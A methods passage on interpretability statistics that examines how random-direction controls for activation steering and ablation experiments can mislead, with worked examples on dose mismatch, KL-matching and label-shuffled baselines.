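The original assignment gives 4.63 in both columns, so testing only that assignment couldn't have distinguished the two explanations. With the letters reassigned, the injections consistently favoured the original letters, and in two cases they moved the score away from the intended meaning.

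We can estimate how much of the original effect came from meaning by averaging the last column over all six assignments. Each meaning is paired with each letter equally often, so a simple preference for certain letters cancels out. The average is 1.0, about a fifth of 4.63. This suggests that the directions carried some of the intended judgment, assuming that the effects of letter and meaning add.

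Part of the problem was where Gao and colleagues recorded the activations. When they recorded them at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the answer options, the preference for the original letters fell by 98%. Most of the preference also came from a small part of the original vector. They identified a few directions that the letters' scores were most sensitive to, and the part of the vector along these directions contained 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect.

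The result doesn't hold in every test. Qwen followed the meaning more than the label when the order of the options was also varied and the letters were replaced with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. On a different dataset, in which models judged actions as bad, ok or good, the average effect followed the meaning under all five reassignments.

Even a score that follows the meaning of a multiple-choice answer may not predict what the model writes. Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors on two Llama 2 models, using both multiple-choice questions and written responses. The refusal vector greatly increased the score of the refusing option but had no clear effect on written responses (a change of −0.13, 95% interval −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.48 but made written responses more sycophantic. An injection test scored on multiple-choice answers could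 therefore disagree with an ablation test scored on written responses only because the response formats differ.

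## Random-direction controls and how they mislead

Even a good signed score doesn't show whether an effect depends on the particular direction v or would follow from any edit of the same kind. Researchers usually check this with a random-direction control, repeating the experiment with a random direction. This is a reasonable comparison for an injection, but for an ablation it usually compares a large edit with almost no edit.

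### The dose mismatch

Suppose an activation on a concept prompt has 4,096 entries, a length of 100, and a component of 20 along v. As a control for injecting 20v, we draw a random unit vector r and inject 20r. This control is norm-matched, meaning that both added vectors have the same length, or dose, of 20.

The usual control for an ablation projects out r instead of v. This subtracts only the activation's component along r. Over many random draws that component averages zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

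|h| / √d = 100 / √4096 ≈ 1.6

where d is the number of entries. Ablating v is therefore a dose of −20, while ablating r is a dose of about 1.6 in one direction or the other.

KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the dose, so ablating v would produce about 164 times the average KL of ablating r even if the model were equally sensitive to both. With norm-matched injections, the ratio would be 1. An experimenter who got both results might conclude that the model depends on v but doesn't respond to it, when the results differ only because the injections matched the doses of v and r and the ablations did not.

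The ratio of 164 is d times the squared cosine between h and v, or 4,096 × 0.2², so it grows with the width of the model. With 8,192 entries and the same cosine, it would be 328. Jalal-Kamali's model has that width. At layer 40, an activation of typical length, 12.1, would have had a component of only about 0.13 along a random direction.

### A ratio of 2,552

*Geometric Evolution Maps* reports a much larger ratio but also gives good reasons to disregard it. The experiment covered 472 model–concept pairs across 29 models. For each pair, it ablated the concept's mean difference and, separately, ten random directions at the same layer. It then measured the separation between concept and neutral texts, which is the distance between their average activations relative to the spread within each group, rather than KL divergence.

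Ablating the concept direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. The paper reports a median ratio of 2,552 between the two reductions but declines to treat it as an effect size. The squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction averages 1/d, where d is the model's width, which is 0.02–0.20% for these models. The random result therefore reflects the model's width, and doubling the width roughly doubles the ratio.

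An earlier pilot had found the highest ratio in Gemma, at 863, and the author took this as a sign that Gemma encodes concepts more precisely. In the full experiment, Gemma had the lowest ratio, at about 1,250. Yet ablating the direction in one of the two Gemma models removed essentially none of the information that a probe could decode, so a ratio above a thousand doesn't guarantee an effective ablation.

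The analysis relies instead on a simple count, which doesn't depend on width. The concept direction beat all ten random directions in every one of the 472 combinations. But the count leaves out 21 other combinations, in which ablating the concept direction failed to reduce the separation. If we count those as failures, the success rate is 472 of 493, or 96%.

The outcome measure also favours the concept direction, because separation depends on the length of the mean difference and the ablation removes that difference. The control does rule out the possibility that projecting out any direction at all would destroy the separation. To show that the model uses the concept direction, the experiment would also have had to measure a change in the model's output.

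### Giving the ablation control a real dose

The simplest repair is to subtract as much along r as the ablation subtracts along v:

h → h − (h·v)r

In the example, this control has a dose of −20, so it tests whether any edit of that size would have the same effect. But it no longer removes a component. The component along r was about 1.6 in size and is now close to −20, about 13 times its usual size, whereas ablating v brings a component of 20 to zero. The control also lengthens the activation from 100 to about 102, while the ablation shortens it to 98, so later rescaling shrinks everything else after the control and amplifies it after the ablation.

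We can correct the length by choosing a random direction with the same component along the average activation as v. Let ĥ be the average activation divided by its length, and u a random unit vector perpendicular to it. The direction 0.2ĥ + 0.98u has a cosine of 0.2 with the average activation, as v does in the example. Projecting this direction out of the average activation subtracts a vector of length 20 and leaves one of length 98. This control is a true projection and subtracts the same amount as ablating v, but it still doesn't remove anything that the model is known to represent.

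Another fix is to ablate the direction for an unrelated concept that is active in the prompt. If a harmful request is in French, we could compare ablating the refusal direction with ablating the direction for French. Both ablations remove an active concept, and if the activations have similar components along the two directions, the edits are similar in size. If only ablating the refusal direction then stops the refusal, neither the size of the edit nor the loss of just any active concept can explain the result.

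It is hard to find a concept that is really unrelated. If an activation has a component of 20 along the direction for French, and that direction has a cosine of 0.3 with v, ablating the French direction also lowers the component along v by 6. The model may also rely on the unrelated concept to interpret the request. Several such concepts make a better control than one, and the experimenter needs to measure the component along each concept's direction on the test prompts.

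Controls built from other concepts have been useful for comparing directions. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six kinds of moral content in OLMo-2 1B and found that their directions had an average cosine of 0.26. Random directions would average zero, but comparing against them doesn't show whether any two probes trained to tell meaningful content from neutral sentences would overlap. Probes for non-moral concepts, trained the same way, had an average cosine of 0.013, so the overlap wasn't a by-product of the method. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that it might still reflect emotional content in general rather than morality.

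### Controls for a false answer

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared four ablations in Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English text, using the same 25 prompts. The prompts were questions that contained a falsehood, such as one asking for the population of London, "capital of France". They selected prompts on which the model went along with the falsehood even though its activations still indicated the true answer.

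They found a direction for each word with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how the residual stream at a given layer affects each token's score. They then projected out the direction for the false answer at every token position, in layers from 61% to 94% of the way through the network. The other three ablations differed only in which direction was projected out.

| Direction ablated | Answers corrected, of 25 | Outputs changed, of 25 |
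|---|---|---|
| False answer | 11 | 22 |
| Random direction | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated token | 0 | 3 |
| True answer | 0 | 12 |

The random direction and the unrelated token left most outputs unchanged, so it isn't surprising that they corrected nothing. Davide and Collovà gave the random vector the same length as the real one, but this has no effect on an ablation, because the projection formula scales every direction to length 1. They needed to match the size of the component that the ablation removes from the activations.

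They put more weight on the control that ablates the direction for the true answer. This ablation changed 12 outputs, which they consider comparable to the 22 changed by the real ablation, and the direction was clearly active in these prompts. But ablating it had almost no chance of correcting an answer. When they ablated the same kind of direction on 116 prompts the model had answered correctly, the true answer disappeared from 99 of them. A fairer control would be the direction for some other word in the question, such as "inhabitants", with a component similar to that of the false answer.

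The result is still fairly good evidence that the false answer's direction mattered, mainly because a generic disturbance can easily change an output but would rarely replace a particular false answer with the true one. However, the ablation made three of the 25 answers worse.

Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe to detect true statements. It was 77% accurate on new prompts, but ablating its direction corrected none of the answers, and they conclude that the model doesn't use that direction when it answers. However, if the activations' component along the probe's direction was as small as their component along a random direction, the ablation barely tested whether the model uses it.

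### Why isotropic directions are a weak baseline

Even with a matched dose, a random direction is an imperfect control because it is unusual for a model to encounter. Most controls use isotropic directions, meaning every direction is equally likely. We draw each entry from the same normal distribution, then scale the resulting vector to length 1.

In a d-dimensional space, a random isotropic vector has on average k/d of its squared length in any given k dimensions. Shafran and Geva found that the output was sensitive to about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions at a time. Suppose the output is equally sensitive to 41 of 4,096 dimensions and unaffected by the rest. A random vector has on average 1% of its squared length in those 41 dimensions, so injecting it produces about 1% of the KL produced by an equally long vector that lies entirely within them. Any such vector would have a much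 larger effect than the random control, whatever concept it represented.

Beating isotropic directions therefore shows that the model is unusually sensitive to v, but not that v represents the intended concept. Other kinds of control direction preserve more of what v and real activations have in common:

| Control direction | How to draw it | Explanation it can help rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Every direction is equally likely | Any edit of this size would work |
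| Covariance-matched | Subtract two artificial activations that vary in the same way as real ones | Any edit along directions in which activations usually vary would work |
| Real difference | Subtract the activations from two unrelated texts | Any difference between real texts would work |
| Principal-component | Combine at random the few directions along which activations vary most | Any edit along the dominant directions would work |
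| Label-shuffled | Recompute the mean difference after swapping the labels of randomly chosen pairs | The examples and the method would produce an effective direction without the right labels |
| Unrelated concept | Learn a direction for another concept in the same way | Any concept direction would work |

### The dispute over autoencoder errors

The choice of baseline changed the interpretation of a result about GPT-2. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders were "pathological". Replacing an activation with an autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of it changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in an isotropic random direction, so the size of the errors did not seem to explain their effect.

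Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with better baselines. They drew pairs of artificial activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference within each pair as the control direction. On about 2 million tokens of web text, these directions changed predictions much more than isotropic ones did. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the autoencoder errors produced nearly the same KL as this baseline, so they no longer looked pathological. The gap between the errors and the baseline varied considerably across layers, so the new baseline may not explain all of the original result.

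They also found a flaw in an earlier baseline, from the Apollo Research study of activation plateaus that Heimersheim had co-written. That study had moved an activation h towards another activation g. Moving a fraction t of the way gives

(1 − t)h + tg

so going a tenth of the way also removes a tenth of everything in h. The edit is partly an injection of g and partly an ablation of the whole original activation. Directions that included this removal changed the output more than those that didn't, which Lee and Heimersheim relate to a finding by Jack Lindsey that ablating a feature has a much larger effect than doubling it.

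The Apollo study had also found that moving h towards a real activation had a larger effect than moving it towards an artificial one. When Lee and Heimersheim instead added differences between two other activations, which removed nothing from h, the real and artificial versions had almost the same effect. The larger effect of real activations had come mostly from removing part of h.

The choice of baseline also matters for autoencoder features. Lee and Heimersheim found that all the features they tested had a larger effect than isotropic random directions. Compared with covariance-matched random directions, some had a larger effect and others a smaller one, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many features it used for each activation. These results are averages from one small model, and the pattern was less clear in individual cases.

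### Norm-matching and KL-matching

Norm-matching gives two injections the same length, but the model may be much more sensitive to one of them. KL-matching instead scales each random direction r until injecting it changes predictions on unrelated text by the same KL as injecting v. If v produces 100 times as much KL as r at the same dose, the matching dose along r is about ten times as large.

If v has a larger effect than a norm-matched control, the length of the edit alone can't explain the effect, and if v also has a larger effect than a KL-matched control, neither can the amount of general disturbance, at least as measured on that text. But the KL-matched control's extra length may itself make the model fail at the task. If the injection along v is half as long as the activation, a control ten times as long would be five times the activation's length, and the output may then hardly depend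 on the prompt.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injecting random vectors had almost none of the effect of injecting concept vectors with the same norm. Each vector was injected at one of ten positions in a prompt, and the model was asked to name the position or say that nothing had changed. With concept vectors, the three models named the right position 44–66% of the time on average. With random vectors, accuracy stayed below the 10% expected from guessing among the positions. Accuracy can fall below chance because a model that always answers "none" scores zero.

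This shows that the models couldn't locate an injected vector from its length alone. But they may have located the concept vectors because those disturbed the computation more than the random ones did, not because they recognised the concepts. The researchers also chose the layer and strength that worked best for concept vectors and kept the 300 concepts with the highest accuracy in calibration, but they didn't do the same for random directions. A fairer comparison would tune and select the random directions in the same way, or match the random and concept vectors by KL divergence.

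KL-matching an ablation is harder, because an ablation changes the activations by different amounts on different prompts. Suppose the component along v is 20 on concept prompts but 2 on unrelated text. If we match a fixed random vector to the ablation on the unrelated text, and the model is equally sensitive to both directions, the vector will have a length of about 2. On a concept prompt, the control would then change the activations by only a tenth as much as the ablation does. Matching on a separate set of concept prompts avoids this.

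Once the control is matched to v on KL, the two will have about the same KL on similar prompts, whatever v represents. Any difference between them therefore has to be measured with another outcome, such as the score of concept words relative to alternatives or the share of responses that are refusals.

### SteerCheck

Luo and colleagues designed SteerCheck to test whether an injection's effect is specific to its direction. They applied it to the sycophancy direction described in the previous section, at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They scaled every direction so that injecting it produced a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 nats on neutral prompts, without looking at its effect on sycophancy. They again measured the average change in the relative score of the desired answer, which was 4.23 for the learned direction.

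They compared this with 320 directions from each of three families: isotropic directions, random combinations of the activations' top eight principal components, and label-shuffled directions. To make a label-shuffled direction, they flipped the sign of the difference between the two activations in each training pair with probability one half, then averaged the differences as usual.

| | Isotropic | Principal-component | Label-shuffled |
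|---|---|---|---|
| Effect exceeded by 5% of the draws | 2.35 | 3.84 | 4.12 |
| Draws with at least the learned direction's effect | 0 of 320 | 0 of 320 | 4 of 320 |
| Corrected p-value | 0.0093 | 0.0093 | 0.0156 |
| Result at the 0.01 threshold | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Standard deviation of the cosine with the learned direction | 0.014 | 0.338 | 0.577 |
| Share of draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 | 0% | 7.8% | 25.3% |

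The p-value is the share of all directions, including the learned one, that do at least as well as the learned one. If none of the 320 random directions does, the p-value is 1/321, or 0.0031, which rises to 0.0093 after correction for three comparisons. If four do, it is 5/321, or 0.0156, which the correction leaves unchanged because it is the largest of the three p-values. At the more common threshold of 0.05, the average effect would have passed against all three families of random directions.

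The label-shuffled directions were so hard to beat because some of them were nearly the same as the learned direction. The four that exceeded it had cosines with it of 0.80 to 0.93. Shuffling can produce this similarity because of how the training pairs are averaged. In the extreme case where every pair differs along exactly the same line, reversing some of the pairs shortens the average or flips its sign but leaves it on that line. Once we scale it to the same KL as v, the control is either v or −v.

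Luo and colleagues give a measure of how serious this problem is. If d_i is the difference between the two activations in pair i, the cosines between the shuffled directions and v have a standard deviation of approximately

A = rms(d_i·v) / rms(|d_i|)

where rms is the root mean square over all pairs. For the sycophancy direction, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Adding more training pairs doesn't reduce A in itself. A tends to be high when the individual pairs agree about the direction, so a cleaner set of examples can make the control harder to beat. In 21 combinations of model, layer and training set, all from two related series of Qwen models, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

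As Luo and colleagues emphasise, this overlap doesn't invalidate the p-value. The test is valid if either order of each pair would have been equally likely had there been no real link to the concept. But if v fails the test, that doesn't show that directions unrelated to v work as well as v.

Isotropic directions, by contrast, nearly all had cosines with v within 0.03 of zero, so they covered almost none of the plausible alternatives to v. They still raised the score by 1.12 on average, about 26% of v's effect. Since a random direction r and its opposite −r are equally likely to be drawn, a linear response would have averaged about zero. The average increase must therefore come from a nonlinear response to the perturbation, and if v had been compared only with the unmodified model, all of that increase would have been attributed to v.

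The effect also rose steeply with a control direction's cosine with the learned direction, then levelled off. Across all 960 control directions, those with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the learned direction's effect on average, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. Directions that pointed almost the opposite way, with a cosine of about −0.9, had −80% of the effect. The effect therefore depends on the direction and its sign, but many other directions would have worked nearly as well. These results cover only one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the three families differ in more than their cosines.

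SteerCheck also requires the direction to work on the items where it does worst. The seventh-smallest effect among the 128 test items had to beat the corresponding value for the control directions. It was −1.5 and failed against all three families of controls by a wide margin. The direction therefore failed overall, even though its average effect beat two of the three families. Luo and colleagues don't treat this as evidence that the direction is nonspecific, because they don't know how often a specific direction would pass the requirement.

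Some directions can pass the test. With 999 draws per family and 512 test items, a direction for continuing English text in French passed every part of it in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A direction for less toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. The test assumes that either order of each pair is equally likely, and none of the three passes was robust to a slight violation of that assumption.

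The average effect is also an insensitive measure. Luo and colleagues built artificial directions with a known cosine to the direction along which the behaviour score rises fastest. They compared each one with 100 random draws from each of three families, and it had to beat 95% of a family's draws to pass. The artificial directions reliably passed for all three families only at a cosine of 0.20. The learned direction's cosine was 0.15, so a test that requires passing for all three would probably miss many directions about as effective as the learned one.

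Testing some alternative explanations requires different prompts rather than more random directions. Luo and colleagues also tested 64 facts, each in one prompt where the user was wrong about the fact and another where the user was right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, the injection raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered the correct answer's score when the user was right. In those three, the direction seems to have made the models more inclined to disagree with the user rather than more accurate.

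### The same controls on other behaviours

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran three of these controls on a wider range of seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj chose layers and strengths on separate data, which gave 109 injections, and tested each one against 20 control directions of each kind. He matched the KL on 48 prompts about the other behaviours.

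The outcome was how much the injection changed the probability of the answer it was meant to favour, out of two options. The learned directions raised this probability by 12.4 percentage points on average. In every model, the average change for each kind of control was between −1.1 and 1.4 points.

Those averages make the controls look weaker than they were. Isotropic and label-shuffled directions are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so their effects tend to cancel even when each one is large. The spread of the effects is more informative, so the table shows how often the learned direction's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls.

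| Model | Injections tested | Norm-matched | Label-shuffled | KL-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23 | 95.7% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 90.6% | 53.1% | 84.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 100% | 79.2% | 83.3% |

Together, these percentages correspond to 105 of the 109 injections for the norm-matched control, 79 for the label-shuffled one and 92 for the KL-matched one. Raj considers the KL-matched control the strongest, but the label-shuffled directions were harder to beat in three of the four models. The overlap that Luo and colleagues measured would explain this, since some shuffled directions were probably close to the learned one. The KL-matched results for Mistral are less complete than the others because 18% of the attempts to match a random direction failed.

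A direction that passes these controls in one format may not have the same effect in others. Raj ran the controls only on two-option questions and separately had another model rate written responses from 0 to 4. For hallucination, the average rating was 1.86 without injection and about 2.08 whether the direction was added or subtracted. When opposite injections have the same effect, the cause is more likely a generic disturbance than the concept.

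### How many random directions are enough

With n random directions, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), which is its value when v beats all of them. *Geometric Evolution Maps* uses ten draws, so the p-value for any single combination of model and concept can't be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws, and 0.01 at least 99. With three families and the correction Luo and colleagues used, getting all three p-values below 0.01 takes at least 300 draws from each family.

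The same limit applies to other tests that compare a result with random rearrangements. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the six moral directions fall into the two groups of three that moral psychologists have proposed. There are only ten ways to split six directions into two groups of three, so the p-value could not have been below 0.10 even if the proposed split had fitted best.

Percentiles from a few draws are imprecise too. With 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile is close to the largest value. A 21st draw from the same distribution would exceed that largest value about 5% of the time, not 2.5%. Raj therefore treats his percentages as descriptive rather than as significance tests.

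Testing more prompts doesn't make up for testing too few random directions. Davide and Collovà compare two ablations on 25 prompts, one that corrected 11 answers and one that corrected none, and report a p-value of 0.001. That calculation treats the prompts as the sample, so it shows that the difference between those two ablations is unlikely to be due to chance, but not how much the result would vary with other random directions.

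Ratios are unreliable when the control has almost no effect. In the example at the start of this section, dividing by the average KL from ablating a random direction gives a ratio of 164. But half of all random directions have a component below about 1.05, so the median ratio is about 360. A few random directions have components so close to zero that they give ratios in the millions, and the average of the individual ratios has no finite value.

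The figures in *Geometric Evolution Maps* show the same instability. Dividing the average concept reduction of 66.3% by the average random reduction of 0.07% gives about 950, while the median of the individual ratios was 2,552. Dividing by the spread of the controls doesn't help either, because in eight of the 472 combinations the ten random ablations showed no measurable variation, so the standardised difference was infinite. Reporting both effects in their original units, with the result of every random draw, avoids these problems.

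### What a report of both tests should state

Most of the misreadings above would be easy to spot if papers gave a few more numbers. For a direction tested by both injection and ablation, a report should state:

- how the researchers learned the direction, and the layers and token positions at which they injected and ablated it
- the typical activation length and the mean and spread of the component along v, on both concept prompts and neutral prompts
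- the dose of each intervention, as a multiple of the contrast and of the activation length
- how they drew the control directions, how many they drew, and each one's cosine with v
- what they matched, and the dose that each control ablation actually delivered
- a signed measure of the concept for both tests on the same prompts, with the KL as a separate measure of disturbance
- the results for individual prompts and individual control directions, including any that they excluded
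- for a null result, the smallest effect that the test could have detected
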